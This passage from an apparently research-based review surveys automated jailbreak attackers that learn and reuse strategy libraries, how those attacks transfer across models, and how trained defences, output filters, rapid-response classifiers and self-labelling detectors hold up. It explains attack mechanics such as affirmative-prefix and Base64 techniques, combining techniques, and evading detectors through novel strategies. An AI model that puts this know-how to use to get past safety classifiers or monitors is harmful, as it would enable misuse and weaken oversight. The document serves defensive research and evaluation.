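| MemoAttack | Changing strategies and inventing new ones | 86.0% | 19.5 |
| ASTRA | Nothing | 71.9% | 2.9 |
| ASTRA | Retrieval from the library | 48.5% | 3.9 |
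| ASTRA | Summaries (it retrieves raw logs instead) | 61.7% | 3.9 |
| ASTRA | The ineffective tier | 65.4% | 3.1 |

The two programs count attempts differently, so figures in the last column are comparable only within the same program. MemoAttack's count includes prompts that the program filters out before they reach the target.

The comparison between MemoAttack with and without memory is the cleanest evidence in this group of studies. Both versions used the same attacking model, the same goals and the same limit of 80 attempts per goal, so extra attempts cannot explain the difference. The version with memory succeeded on 34 goals where the version without it failed, and the reverse happened on only two.

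The attempts column covers only the goals on which each version succeeded, so it understates how many attempts the memory saves. When failed goals are included, the full program used about 18 attempts per success and the memory-free version about 57. The gap is widest for an attacker who can make only a few attempts. With a limit of 20 attempts per goal, the full program succeeded on 90% of goals and the memory-free version on 21%.

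Selection and abstraction, two of the abilities that define a learning attacker, have measurable effects beyond those of keeping records. When MemoAttack chose from its library at random, it used about as many resources per success as it did with no memory. In ASTRA, access to raw logs of past attempts raised average success from 48.5% to 61.7%, and replacing the logs with summarised strategies raised it to 71.9%. Retrieval also helped ASTRA against the most resistant target, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it raised the success rate from 17.5% to 36.0% of requests.

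Zhang and colleagues also ran MemoAttack on 400 goals in sequence. The first 50 goals took an average of 19.7 attempts each, and the last 50 took 10.9. Most of the drop came late, with the average still about 16 for goals 101 to 200, then 11 for goals 201 to 400. The researchers did not run a version without memory for comparison, but they had shuffled the goals, so a long run of easier goals is unlikely to explain the drop.

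The paper describes a pool of 300 goals for this stage but reports a run of 400. If the last 100 were repeats, they would have been easier. The discrepancy probably matters little, because the last 50 goals took almost as many attempts as the 150 before them.

Before this run, MemoAttack had made 1,145 attempts to build its first library. The program builds the library by attacking other goals without stored strategies until it has succeeded on 50 of them. An attacker who wanted those 50 answers anyway would get the library with little extra work.

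Across 232 goals in the logs, 28% of attempts that reused a stored strategy succeeded outright, compared with 14% of those that altered a strategy and 10% of those that invented one. The true advantage of reuse over invention is probably smaller, because the program tends to reuse a strategy when it already has one that fits and to invent one when it is stuck. Even the measured ratio of about three to one is well below the twenty to one assumed in the introduction's hypothetical example.

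In the same logs, MemoAttack used 730 strategies, 534 of them only once, and a single family of related strategies accounted for 169 of the 294 successes that the program credited to its library. This concentration could help defenders. A patch that covered the family would have blocked more than half of those successes, at least until the attacker adapted, while a patch for any one strategy in it would have blocked far fewer. A developer could see which families to cover first by collecting the strategies that work best in its own red teaming. Zhang and colleagues suggest turning such strategies into tests and monitoring rules, but they ran no experiments on defence.

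### Taking a library to new goals and new models

A strategy library is more dangerous if an attacker can build it on one model and use it against others. Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies by attacking Llama 2 7B, then used it unchanged on other targets. With the same attacking model, it succeeded on 41.3% of requests to Llama 3 70B and 48.0% of requests to Gemini Pro. When Gemini Pro was also the attacker, the success rate against Gemini Pro rose to 63.2%. Further learning on a new target always added less than five percentage points. In a separate test, switching to an unfamiliar set of harmful requests reduced the success rate by less than 4%.

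ASTRA's library also worked for attackers that had not built it. GLM-4.5, which built the library, succeeded on 93.8% of requests to GPT-4o with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, succeeded on 86.0% with the same library. A capable attacker could therefore pass its library to less capable ones as a file.

Neither test included an empty-library run on the new target or with the new attacker, so they show that the attacks still worked but not how much the library contributed. RedDarwin provides a better comparison because Ma and colleagues tested the old and revised attacks side by side. The coding agent revised all 47 attacks using 50 harmful goals and four development models. The average success rate rose from 18.8% to 47.3%, and 44 of the 47 attacks improved.

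Part of that gain arose because the agent tuned the attacks on the same goals and models used to score them. Ma and colleagues therefore froze the attacks and tested the best ones on 50 new goals and three models the agent had not used: GLM-5.3 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MiniMax M3. On those models, eleven attacks that the agent had revised, combined or invented averaged 64.6%, compared with 37.5% for the five best originals.

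The results varied by model. The newer attacks averaged 87% on MiniMax M3, compared with 40% for the originals, and 61% on GLM-5.3 Flash, compared with 27%. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, the newer attacks averaged 45% and the originals 46%. One new attack that had succeeded on 96.5% of goals during development succeeded on 12% on that model. Some of what the agent had learned applies widely, and some applies mainly to the models it practised on.

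An attacker with a varied library can try more than one attack, though. In another test, coding agents could choose among the attacks and adapt them, with 10 queries per goal. The stronger agent, Kimi-Code, succeeded on 100% of goals against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. The result for Sol may be partly due to the development models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna from the same family. Ma and colleagues did not test OpenAI's newer and more resistant GPT-6 Astra.

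A repeat of the Gemini test on 20 goals was meant to separate the library's effect from the agent's own skill. Kimi-Code succeeded on 25% of the goals without stored attacks, 50% with the original 47 and 75% with the full library. A second agent, Grok-Build, went from 30% to 50% with the full library. On the first query alone, the full library raised Kimi-Code's success from 20% to 45% but lowered Grok-Build's from 10% to 5%. Each goal counts for 5 percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little.

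The revision results also come closest to a test of how attackers recover from patches. The 47 methods date from 2023 to 2026, and newer models refuse many of them. Fifteen of the methods, in their original form, succeeded on fewer than 5% of goals. After revision, each of the fifteen succeeded on more than 14%, and their average was 37%.

Most of that recovery happened on the three weaker development models. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four, fourteen of the fifteen still succeeded on 6% of goals or fewer, but the fifteenth went from 0% to 96%. An attacker needs only one that works, so a developer who looked at the average would overestimate how well Luna's training had held up.

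This is still a rough substitute for watching attackers respond to a patch. Some of the fifteen may never have worked well on models like these, and a generic version of an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to safety training.

### How far the results apply to real attacks

In all these experiments the target stayed the same while the attacker learned. The studies therefore test how well attackers record, abstract and select strategies much better than they test how well attackers revise them after the defence changes. MemoAttack's rules for retiring and reviving strategies should help when a developer deploys a new classifier, but their measured benefit comes from changes in the goals. The results so far don't show whether a patch covering a whole family of strategies would destroy much of the library's value or whether the program would recover within a few dozen attempts.

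The experiments take their goals from standard lists, which probably favours a program with memory. ASTRA looks up strategies by how similar the requests are, so it benefits when a list contains several versions of the same request. AutoDAN-Turbo's main test used the same 400 requests it had learned from, although it did only slightly worse on new ones, which suggests that it had not merely memorised them. Real attackers may want one specific answer, and they would then have to build their library on other goals first, which the transfer results suggest can work.

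In ASTRA, MemoAttack and RedDarwin, the same model judged whether an attack had succeeded and supplied the scores from which the attacker learned. Such an attacker can learn to get high scores without getting useful answers. AutoDAN-Turbo is less exposed to this problem because one model scored its attempts during learning and a separate classifier measured its success.

Human ratings have been fairly close to the automatic ones. Ma and colleagues had 100 answers rated by two people, who counted 42% and 45% as successes, compared with the judge's 47%. Three outside experts rated 100 of MemoAttack's answers on a ten-point scale and came within a point of the automatic score in 92% of cases. However, agreement on whether an answer complies doesn't show that the answer would help anyone do harm. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 57.7% of requests by its main measure, but its answers averaged only 0.25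 out of 1 on StrongREJECT, a grading system designed to give low marks to empty or vague answers.

Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. Ma and colleagues recorded an average success rate of 13.5% for the original AutoDAN-Turbo on their four development models. Zhang and colleagues recorded between 75% and 81% for the same attack on three other recent models, after a warm-up and with up to 80 attempts per goal. They chose targets on which older attacks sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded, and did not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5. The comparisons within each paper are much more reliable than its headline success rate.

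The experiments also leave out most of the system around a deployed model. The attacking programs faced no account bans, and nobody searched their past conversations for misuse. Liu and colleagues did add some filters in a side test. One of them, a classifier called Llama Guard 3, lowered ASTRA's success rate on GPT-4o only from 93.8% to 86.3%, but it is older and weaker than the classifiers Anthropic and OpenAI now run.

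Bans and monitoring would matter more to a program that has to learn on the model it attacks. MemoAttack's 400-goal run and its warm-up took 6,809 attempts in total, and a provider would probably notice thousands of harmful requests from one account. An attacker can avoid much of this exposure by learning on an open model such as Llama 2 or GPT-OSS, which was one of RedDarwin's four development models. Anyone can run these models on their own computers, where no provider sees the failed attempts. The provider of the final target would then see only the last few queries, after the attacker had done most of its learning.

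## Experiments on fixed defences under adaptive attack

A stored strategy is valuable because it works on many different requests, so the weakness it exploits must lie in the model's training. Researchers have tried to explain where such weaknesses come from and have tested defences meant to remove them. In these tests, attackers adapted to each defence while it stayed fixed.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

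In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes of failures in safety training that researchers still cite. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two aims conflict with the third. In one attack, the researchers instructed the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The model followed the instruction because it looked harmless, and a refusal was then an unlikely continuation. This worked on 22% of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The rate fell to 6% when the researchers replaced the agreeable phrase with a neutral greeting.

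The second cause is mismatched generalisation, in which a model can interpret many more kinds of input than its safety training covers. GPT-4 could read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, but its safety training probably included few harmful requests in that form. A Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 but only 3% of requests to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because the weaker model could not interpret the encoded text. A more capable model can therefore have more gaps in its safety training than its predecessor, unless its developer extends that training to cover the new abilities.

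Combining techniques worked much better than using one alone. A prompt that used both of these techniques and a third succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4, and a longer combination succeeded on 94%.

Blocking one strategy also did little against an attacker that had others. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Role-play attacks that worked on GPT-4 almost always failed on Claude, which refused even a harmless request phrased as role play. Yet for each of the 32 requests tested, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded. Wei and colleagues called this an adaptive attack, although it consists only of trying all 28.

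Later studies looked for the causes inside the model. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Because a model chooses each word to fit the ones before it, an answer that starts to comply tends to go on complying. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that switching off the neurons most important for a model's reasoning made its reasoning much worse but hardly changed its refusals, which suggests that the refusals depended on surface cues. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) cites evidence that models can recognise harmful requests even before safety training. The training then links this recognition to refusal, and a jailbreak can break the link or make a harmful request look harmless to the model. In all these accounts, the model can still produce the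 harmful answer after safety training.

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that combinations of attack techniques still worked on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. One technique alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm, and the best combination succeeded in five. Seven categories are too few for a precise estimate, and most combinations are probably less effective. In *Compositional Jailbreaking* (2026), only 5–14% of technique pairs met both of the study's standards for a working attack. An attacker with a record of which pairs work therefore has a large advantage over one that combines techniques at random.

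Developers can also prepare for known combinations. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 random and 500 expert-designed combinations of 67 attack techniques, most of them public. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert ones were universal. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 and 231 were. None were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests covered the safeguards around each model as well as its training, so the results don't reflect safety training alone.

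Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that change in response to the target's answers. GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse against attackers that could adapt. The UK AI Security Institute kept finding universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks, and a coding agent with RedDarwin's library succeeded on every goal. These tests used different goals and gave attackers different access, so it is unclear from them how much of the difference came from adaptation.

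### Twelve defences against attackers that adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran fixed and adaptive attacks on the same 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually based on tests against a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose automated attack with a small budget.

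Three of the defences changed the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. Three more retrained the model on examples of attacks, and four used a separate classifier to screen text. The last two relied on information hidden from the attacker. One of them, Data Sentinel, prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure to repeat the key as a sign of an injected instruction.

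Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, each of which proposes an attack, scores the result and uses the best attempts to make the next proposal. The gradient attacker uses the target's internal numbers to calculate which pieces of text to change. The reinforcement learning attacker updates its own parameters after each group of attempts, and it also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. The human attackers were more than 500 people who entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

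Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an AI agent reads material that may contain injected instructions. The table compares a standard attack template from AgentDojo with the search attack. The last column counts only cases where the search succeeded.

| Model | Added defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
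| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON (hidden information) | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 49% | 82 |

MetaSecAlign is Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against prompt injection, so the first two rows show the effect of that training. The training cut the success rate of the fixed attack by six-sevenths. The search attack still succeeded almost every time, though it needed about 23 more queries, which is a short delay for an attacker that can make a few dozen attempts.

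PIGuard was among the most resistant defences, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Defences against jailbreaks did no better than those against prompt injection. The reinforcement learning attacker defeated Circuit Breakers, which retrains a model to resist harmful requests, on every HarmBench request.

Some of the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks may come from the number of attempts. In a separate test on open models, Nguyen and colleagues sent each harmful request 100 times unchanged, and half of the requests produced at least one answer that a strict judge counted as harmful. Repeating the fixed AgentDojo attack as often as the search attack would show how much adaptation adds. The distinction matters less to developers, since real attackers can both repeat attacks and adapt them.

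People were still the best attackers. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search tried, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. That comparison favours people because it pools the efforts of up to several hundred of them, but the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

The study tested whether attackers with generous budgets could break each defence. It provides less evidence about the resources an attacker would need against a provider that bans accounts and limits queries. The automated attackers also started from scratch on each defence, so the results do not show how much time a strategy library would have saved them.

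### Narrow training sets and checks outside the model

These defences may have failed because they learned from too few strategies, so their failures do not prove that every fixed defence must fail. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, using seven defences on two small open models. On Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. Fixed attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks on these three reached as much as 50%.

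The choice of test cases probably exaggerates this gap. The team ran fixed attacks on 420 cases but adaptive attacks on only 40, because adaptive attacks take a lot of resources. For those 40, it picked cases where a simple attack had already worked on the undefended model.

A training experiment by He and colleagues gives more direct evidence that training on a narrow range of attacks leaves a defender vulnerable to others. They had an attacker generate new examples by reinforcement learning and added them to a defender's training data. Once the attacker found something that worked, it had no incentive to try anything else, so its examples clustered around two templates. Training on them reduced the average success rate of five unfamiliar fixed attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%. But the success rate of one of the five rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and an adaptive search still succeeded in 40% of its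 cases.

A low success rate under adaptive attack can also mislead, because the attacker may have been weak. *RAISED* (2026) describes a newer trained defence against which an adaptive attack mostly failed. The attacker's score stayed at zero in most runs, so it had nothing to learn from, and the paper claims robustness only against fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that generated attacks usually beat fixed ones on strong defences, with exceptions that a larger search budget might remove. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a defence that runs outside the model held the standard attack to a 4.2% success rate and an adaptive one to 2.6%. The paper warns that a single handwritten attack on a weak model cannot show that the defence is strong.

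In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker much more time. They put three secrets, such as an access code, in a model's hidden instructions and tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Their attacker had over 40 strategies and tracked which ones it had used. It made ten attempts in each round, rewriting the best earlier ones, using what it had learned from the model's answers, and trying neglected strategies.

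Most of the defences still looked fairly good after 25 rounds. In longer runs, all five single defences that screened prompts or instructed the model failed. The weakest lasted 39 rounds and the strongest, a version of Prompt Sandwiching, lasted 277. The attacker would score close to zero for a long time and then extract nearly everything in a single round. A developer who stopped testing Prompt Sandwiching after 25 rounds would have recorded a worst leak of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the worst leak eventually reached 0.95.

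Only the two configurations with an output filter had no leaks in 500 rounds. The filter is ordinary program code that blocks any answer containing text from the hidden instructions, so a prompt cannot disable it. The researchers detected leaks in much the same way, by searching answers for the exact secrets and phrases. If the model had disclosed a secret in code or one letter at a time, both the filter and the scoring could have missed it. The result therefore shows only that the filter blocks exact copies. Most of the researchers also work for a company that sells this kind of testing.

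One result favours defences that rely on the model. When Deep and colleagues combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, but none scored above 0.10. Since each exposed secret adds 0.30 to the score, none of these leaks revealed a readable secret. The combination held for 500 rounds, although each defence in it had failed alone in under 300.

An output filter of this kind would not stop most jailbreaks. Its designers can list the three secrets in advance, but nobody can list every sentence that would help someone build a weapon. Developers have to detect those sentences with trained classifiers, which attackers can adapt to.

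### Training on the skills that attacks share

The strongest argument for static safety training is that attackers may have fewer new ideas than it seems. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) proposed that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. A skill is one component of an attack, such as giving a request a false purpose. If the hypothesis is right, developers can prepare a model for attacks that nobody has devised yet by training it against these skills.

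Dabas and colleagues collected 32 attack papers published over two years. An automated process extracted the skills from each attack and merged overlapping ones into a smaller dictionary of basic skills, or primitives. The researchers then examined how well skills from earlier attacks could explain later attacks that were not used to build the dictionary. Splitting the attacks by time matters because a random split could have put variants of one attack on both sides, making the unseen attacks look more predictable than they were.

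He and colleagues adapted this method for prompt injection, and their version shows how the mathematics works. A language model describes in words how each known attack operates, and the program turns each description into an embedding. With these embeddings as the columns of a matrix X, the program looks for a matrix V of primitives and a matrix A of weights that minimise

½‖X − VA‖² + α‖A‖₁.

The first term measures how badly the weighted primitives reproduce the descriptions. The second is α times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most weights to zero. Only a few primitives therefore explain each attack, which is what "sparse" means here.

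For a new attack, the program keeps V fixed and looks for a sparse set of weights that reproduces the attack's description. It might find 0.7 of one primitive, 0.5 of another and none of the rest. A language model then reads the descriptions of those primitives and rates from 1 to 5 how fully they account for the attack. A 5 means the attack is a combination of known skills, and a 1 means it contains something new.

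Dabas and colleagues found that small combinations of earlier skills explained unseen attacks well, and that the explanations improved as their dictionary of skills covered more. When they trained models on varied combinations of these skills, the models became substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several turns, and still refused few harmless requests. Covering more skills was key to this improvement, beyond any gain from more data.

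Other findings are also consistent with this hypothesis. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, compared the activations that different families of jailbreak produced inside a model. Families with very different wording produced substantially overlapping activations, and training examples chosen to cover the range of activations taught the model more efficiently than examples chosen for varied wording. The two papers share two authors, so this is not independent confirmation. Nasr and colleagues, a separate group, noticed no completely new strategy when they looked over their search attack's successes. The attacks that RedDarwin revived also fit the hypothesis, since they were revised versions of old methods.

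However, explaining an attack afterwards is easier than preparing for it. A primitive described broadly enough will seem to fit almost any attack. Published attacks may also resemble one another more than secret ones do, because researchers read each other's papers.

A stricter test is whether a model trained this way can resist an attacker that adapts to it. He and colleagues come closest with their own defence, RETA. They rewarded the attacker that generated the training examples for success and also for novelty, which they defined as

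1 − (score − 1)/4,

where the score is the rating from 1 to 5. Repeating a strategy that the dictionary fully explains earns nothing for novelty, while a strategy with a score of 2 earns 0.75. The defender trains on the resulting attacks. It also learns to check, before each action, whether the action follows from what the user asked for.

On Qwen3-4B, the adaptive search succeeded in 50% of cases against a defender trained only on fixed attacks. Training on the generated attacks lowered this to 17.5%, and the full method lowered it to 7.5%, or three of 40 cases. Across six adaptive attacks, the average success rate was 2.9% against the full method, compared with 32.1% against the undefended model and 12.5% against MetaSecAlign.

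The novelty reward's contribution is less clear. The success rate of an unfamiliar attack fell from 50% to 20% over one training run with the reward and rose from 20% to 25% over a run without it. However, the two runs started 30 points apart and ended only five points apart.

RETA slightly reduced the completion rate on clean tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 60.8% of them with RETA and 61.9% without a defence, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 45.4% with RETA and 48.5% without. Under adaptive attack, though, RETA finished the user's task in only 55.8% of cases on Qwen3-4B, compared with 69.2% for MetaSecAlign. It sometimes treated information it needed for the task as suspect.

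### How long one thorough round could last

RETA kept its parameters fixed in these tests, so a model trained once can withstand some adaptive attackers. That protection may also last, because a frozen model does not gain abilities after release and most of the gaps attackers will find already exist on the first day. A developer with a good dictionary could look for them before anyone else does.

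However, the developer cannot train on every combination. A dictionary of 32 primitives allows more than 41,000 combinations of up to four, even without varying the wording. Timm and colleagues estimated that their 67 techniques could produce over 100 million distinct attacks. The model has to generalise from a sample, and an attacker needs only one combination on which it fails. Dabas and colleagues found that explanations improved with coverage, which also implies that smaller dictionaries had missed something.

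The next model will probably understand kinds of input that its predecessor could not, as GPT-4 did with Base64, so a skill that was useless against the old model may work on the new one. The developer can keep the dictionary but has to extend it and train again.

In the earlier illustration of patching, with one new line of attack a month and no patches, the chance that at least one worked rose from zero at release to 95% after three months. If broader training blocked nine in ten of the new lines in advance, which is close to the proportion by which RETA reduced adaptive success on Qwen3-4B, the chance would be 26% after three months and 63% after ten. To keep it below 5% for a full year, the training would have to block about 99.6% of new lines before anyone had used them.

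## Experiments on defences updated from observed attacks

A developer can also update its defences after each new attack appears. It then doesn't have to predict what attackers will invent, but it has to react before they do much harm. Most experiments on this approach update a classifier or a memory placed in front of the model and leave the model unchanged.

### The five steps of an update

An update has five steps, and each can fail.

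- Notice: the defender finds an attack that got through. A missed attack raises no alarm, so it can stay open for a long time.
- Label: a person or a program decides whether the input really was an attack. A wrong label teaches the defence to allow attacks or to refuse harmless requests.
- Generalise: the defender turns a few examples into something that covers the whole strategy. If the result is too narrow, the attacker returns with a variant, and if it is too broad, honest users get refusals.
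- Retrain: the defender trains a new classifier or adds an entry to a memory. The new version may handle older attacks worse than the previous one did.
- Deploy: the defender tests the new version and puts it into service. Testing takes time, but without it the defender may release something worse.

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed most of these steps at Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a small classifier for screening AI conversations. Once Sangfor's staff have at least 30 examples of a new threat, they spend about two hours confirming it and preparing the evidence. Software then takes about five hours to generate 4,000 training examples, three to check and select them, and six to retrain the classifier. The total is 16 hours, or 24 if the new classifier needs a corrective round of training. The company's older manual process took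 40 to 90 hours per threat.

These figures exclude the time it takes to notice the threat and collect 30 examples. If that took two weeks, cutting the remaining work from 65 hours to 16 would shorten the total patch time only from 16.7 days to 14.7.

Automation made a bigger difference to the backlog. Sangfor's staff could handle three or four new threats a month by hand, but 15 arrived in about two months in the spring of 2026. By hand alone, unpatched threats would have piled up, as in the queueing models described earlier. The automated process closed 14 of them. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. The models that generate Sangfor's examples are weak in such languages.

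### Generalising from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of responding quickly to jailbreaks instead of trying to resist them all in advance. The researchers gave a defender one successful example of each of six known attack strategies. A language model summarised the strategy behind each example, then used the summary to write about 1,000 variants aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers retrained an input classifier on these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

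Averaged over three protected models, the update cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of attacks using altered versions of those strategies, such as ones with a different encoding, by 93.6%. Of every 1,000 attacks of each kind that would have worked before the update, about 4 using the same strategies and 64 using altered versions still worked.

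The second result is more relevant to an attacker with a strategy library, who would respond to a patch by altering the strategy. If each altered attempt independently had a 6.4% chance of success, an attacker making ten attempts would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once, so the patch would slow the attacker down but not stop it.

The generated variants accounted for much of the improvement. Across both tests, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the team retrained the classifier only on copies of the observed examples, and 1.3% of the time when it used the full set of variants. Peng and colleagues also had a model write text-matching rules. The rules worked almost as well as retraining when the attacker used the same strategies, but much less well when the strategies were altered, probably because the rules matched wording that the attacker could change.

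Some of the variants were faulty. One was supposed to ask for bomb-making instructions but asked how to make an emergency warning device from household items. Training on such examples could teach a classifier to refuse harmless requests, but the refusal rate rose very little, partly because the team reset the classifier's threshold to keep the rate near its old level. The harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts, so the classifier may do worse on other kinds of harmless traffic.

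This experiment mainly tests the generalising and retraining steps. Peng and colleagues assumed that the defender could recognise jailbreaks after they succeeded, and they chose the altered attacks in advance instead of letting an attacker probe the updated classifier. They also pointed out that rapid response offers little protection when a single answer can do great damage.

Sangfor's records suggest that an update to the classifier can cover much of one attack strategy but do little against the next, so the developer needs a new patch for each. Ming and colleagues scored each version of the classifier with F1, a measure out of 100 that falls both when a classifier misses attacks and when it flags harmless inputs. On requests disguised in mathematical notation, the original version scored 58. Five updates for other threats raised this to only 69, and an update for this threat then raised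 it to 97. The same update raised the score on a published attack of the same kind from 77 to 92, although the training data did not include that attack.

### A detector that trains on its own labels

*Rapid Response* tested a single update, whereas in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet and colleagues tracked a detector over ten months of updates. Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023.

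About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a simulation of what users might have tried, and the other 900 come from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. For each day, the simulation drew ten exploits from a pool of 76 on JailbreakChat and attached a harmful request to each. Each draw was equally likely to favour the exploits with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest. The changes over time therefore depend partly on the researchers' assumptions about how users choose jailbreaks.

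A detector trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. To keep up without paying people to label new data, the team used self-labelling. Each week, the current detector labelled that week's prompts, and the team trained a new detector on all the data so far, treating those labels as correct. People had labelled only the starting data.

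The table gives the share of jailbreaks each detector caught.

| Starting data | Retraining | False positive rate | Never retrained | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 1% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
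| One week | Monthly | 1% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |

With a month of starting data, self-labelling did as well as retraining on correct labels. For a service that receives 1,000 attacks among a million daily requests, self-labelling would cut missed attacks from 42 a day to 3, with about 1,000 harmless requests flagged in either case.

With only a week of starting data, the self-trained detector could not get its false positive rate down to 0.1%. At 0.3%, monthly retraining gave almost no benefit, and at 1%, self-labelling did worse than no retraining. The detector had not learned enough to label new prompts reliably, and each round of training reinforced its mistakes. Longer gaps between updates made this worse because the prompts had changed more by the time the detector labelled them. A detector that started with a month of data and retrained monthly still caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in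 the final month, so monthly updates were not a problem in themselves.

The choice of retraining data also mattered. To save money, the team tried retraining the detector on only the half of each week's prompts it was least certain about. It then caught 97.8% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than the detector that was never retrained. Uncertain prompts are the most informative if labelled correctly, but a detector is also most likely to mislabel them.

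Self-labelling worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise each week's new ones and learn from them. People had written these jailbreaks to get past the chatbots of 2023, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. An attacker who did know could switch to a very different strategy or search for an attack that the detector classifies as harmless. The next round of retraining would then use that wrong label and reinforce the error. The 99.7% figure is good evidence that a detector can follow gradual change, but it doesn't show that self-labelling would work against an adaptive attacker.

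### Noticing an unfamiliar attack

Piet and colleagues also tested the self-trained detector on two automated attacks unlike anything in its training data. It caught 10% of the prompts that drew harmful answers in one attack and 14% in the other. Self-labelling would have added most of the prompts it missed to the training data as harmless.

For such cases the team built a monitor that tests a prompt's effects instead of its wording. It starts with prompts that have drawn a harmful answer. A language model separates the suspected exploit from the harmful request, and the monitor tries the exploit on ten other requests, each for a different type of harm. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak. It caught 51% of the prompts from one of the two unfamiliar attacks and 79% from the other.

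On the main dataset, the monitor was less accurate than the self-trained detector. The monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew harmful answers, at a 1% false positive rate. It also acts only after the model gives a harmful answer, and it can miss a jailbreak written for one specific request because the exploit won't work on other requests. Its main use is to find what the detector missed. Of the jailbreaks that slipped past the detector, 57% drew a harmful answer, and the monitor caught three quarters of those.

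*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes another defence, which treats prompts unlike its training data as possible new attacks and updates itself on them. When Ming and colleagues compared this defence with Sangfor's system, it never reacted to two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, because nothing about their form was unusual. It therefore did not update, and the score for one of them stayed at 19 out of 100.

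Sangfor's software measures how far a conversation is from the training data in meaning. It converts each conversation x to an embedding, finds the ten most similar training examples and computes

novelty(x) = 1/10 × Σ (1 − cos(x, xᵢ)),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. The software keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples do, groups similar ones together, and sends a group to staff once it has 30 members. This spares the staff many isolated oddities, but an attacker who uses a new strategy only a few times may never appear in a large enough group. Sangfor has in practice learned of most new harmful topics from its customers.

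### Memories outside the model

An external memory, a defender's version of a strategy library, can speed up the later steps because adding an entry requires no retraining. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the basic design, in which the model's parameters stay fixed while a memory that starts empty collects safety rules from past attacks and supplies them with later prompts.

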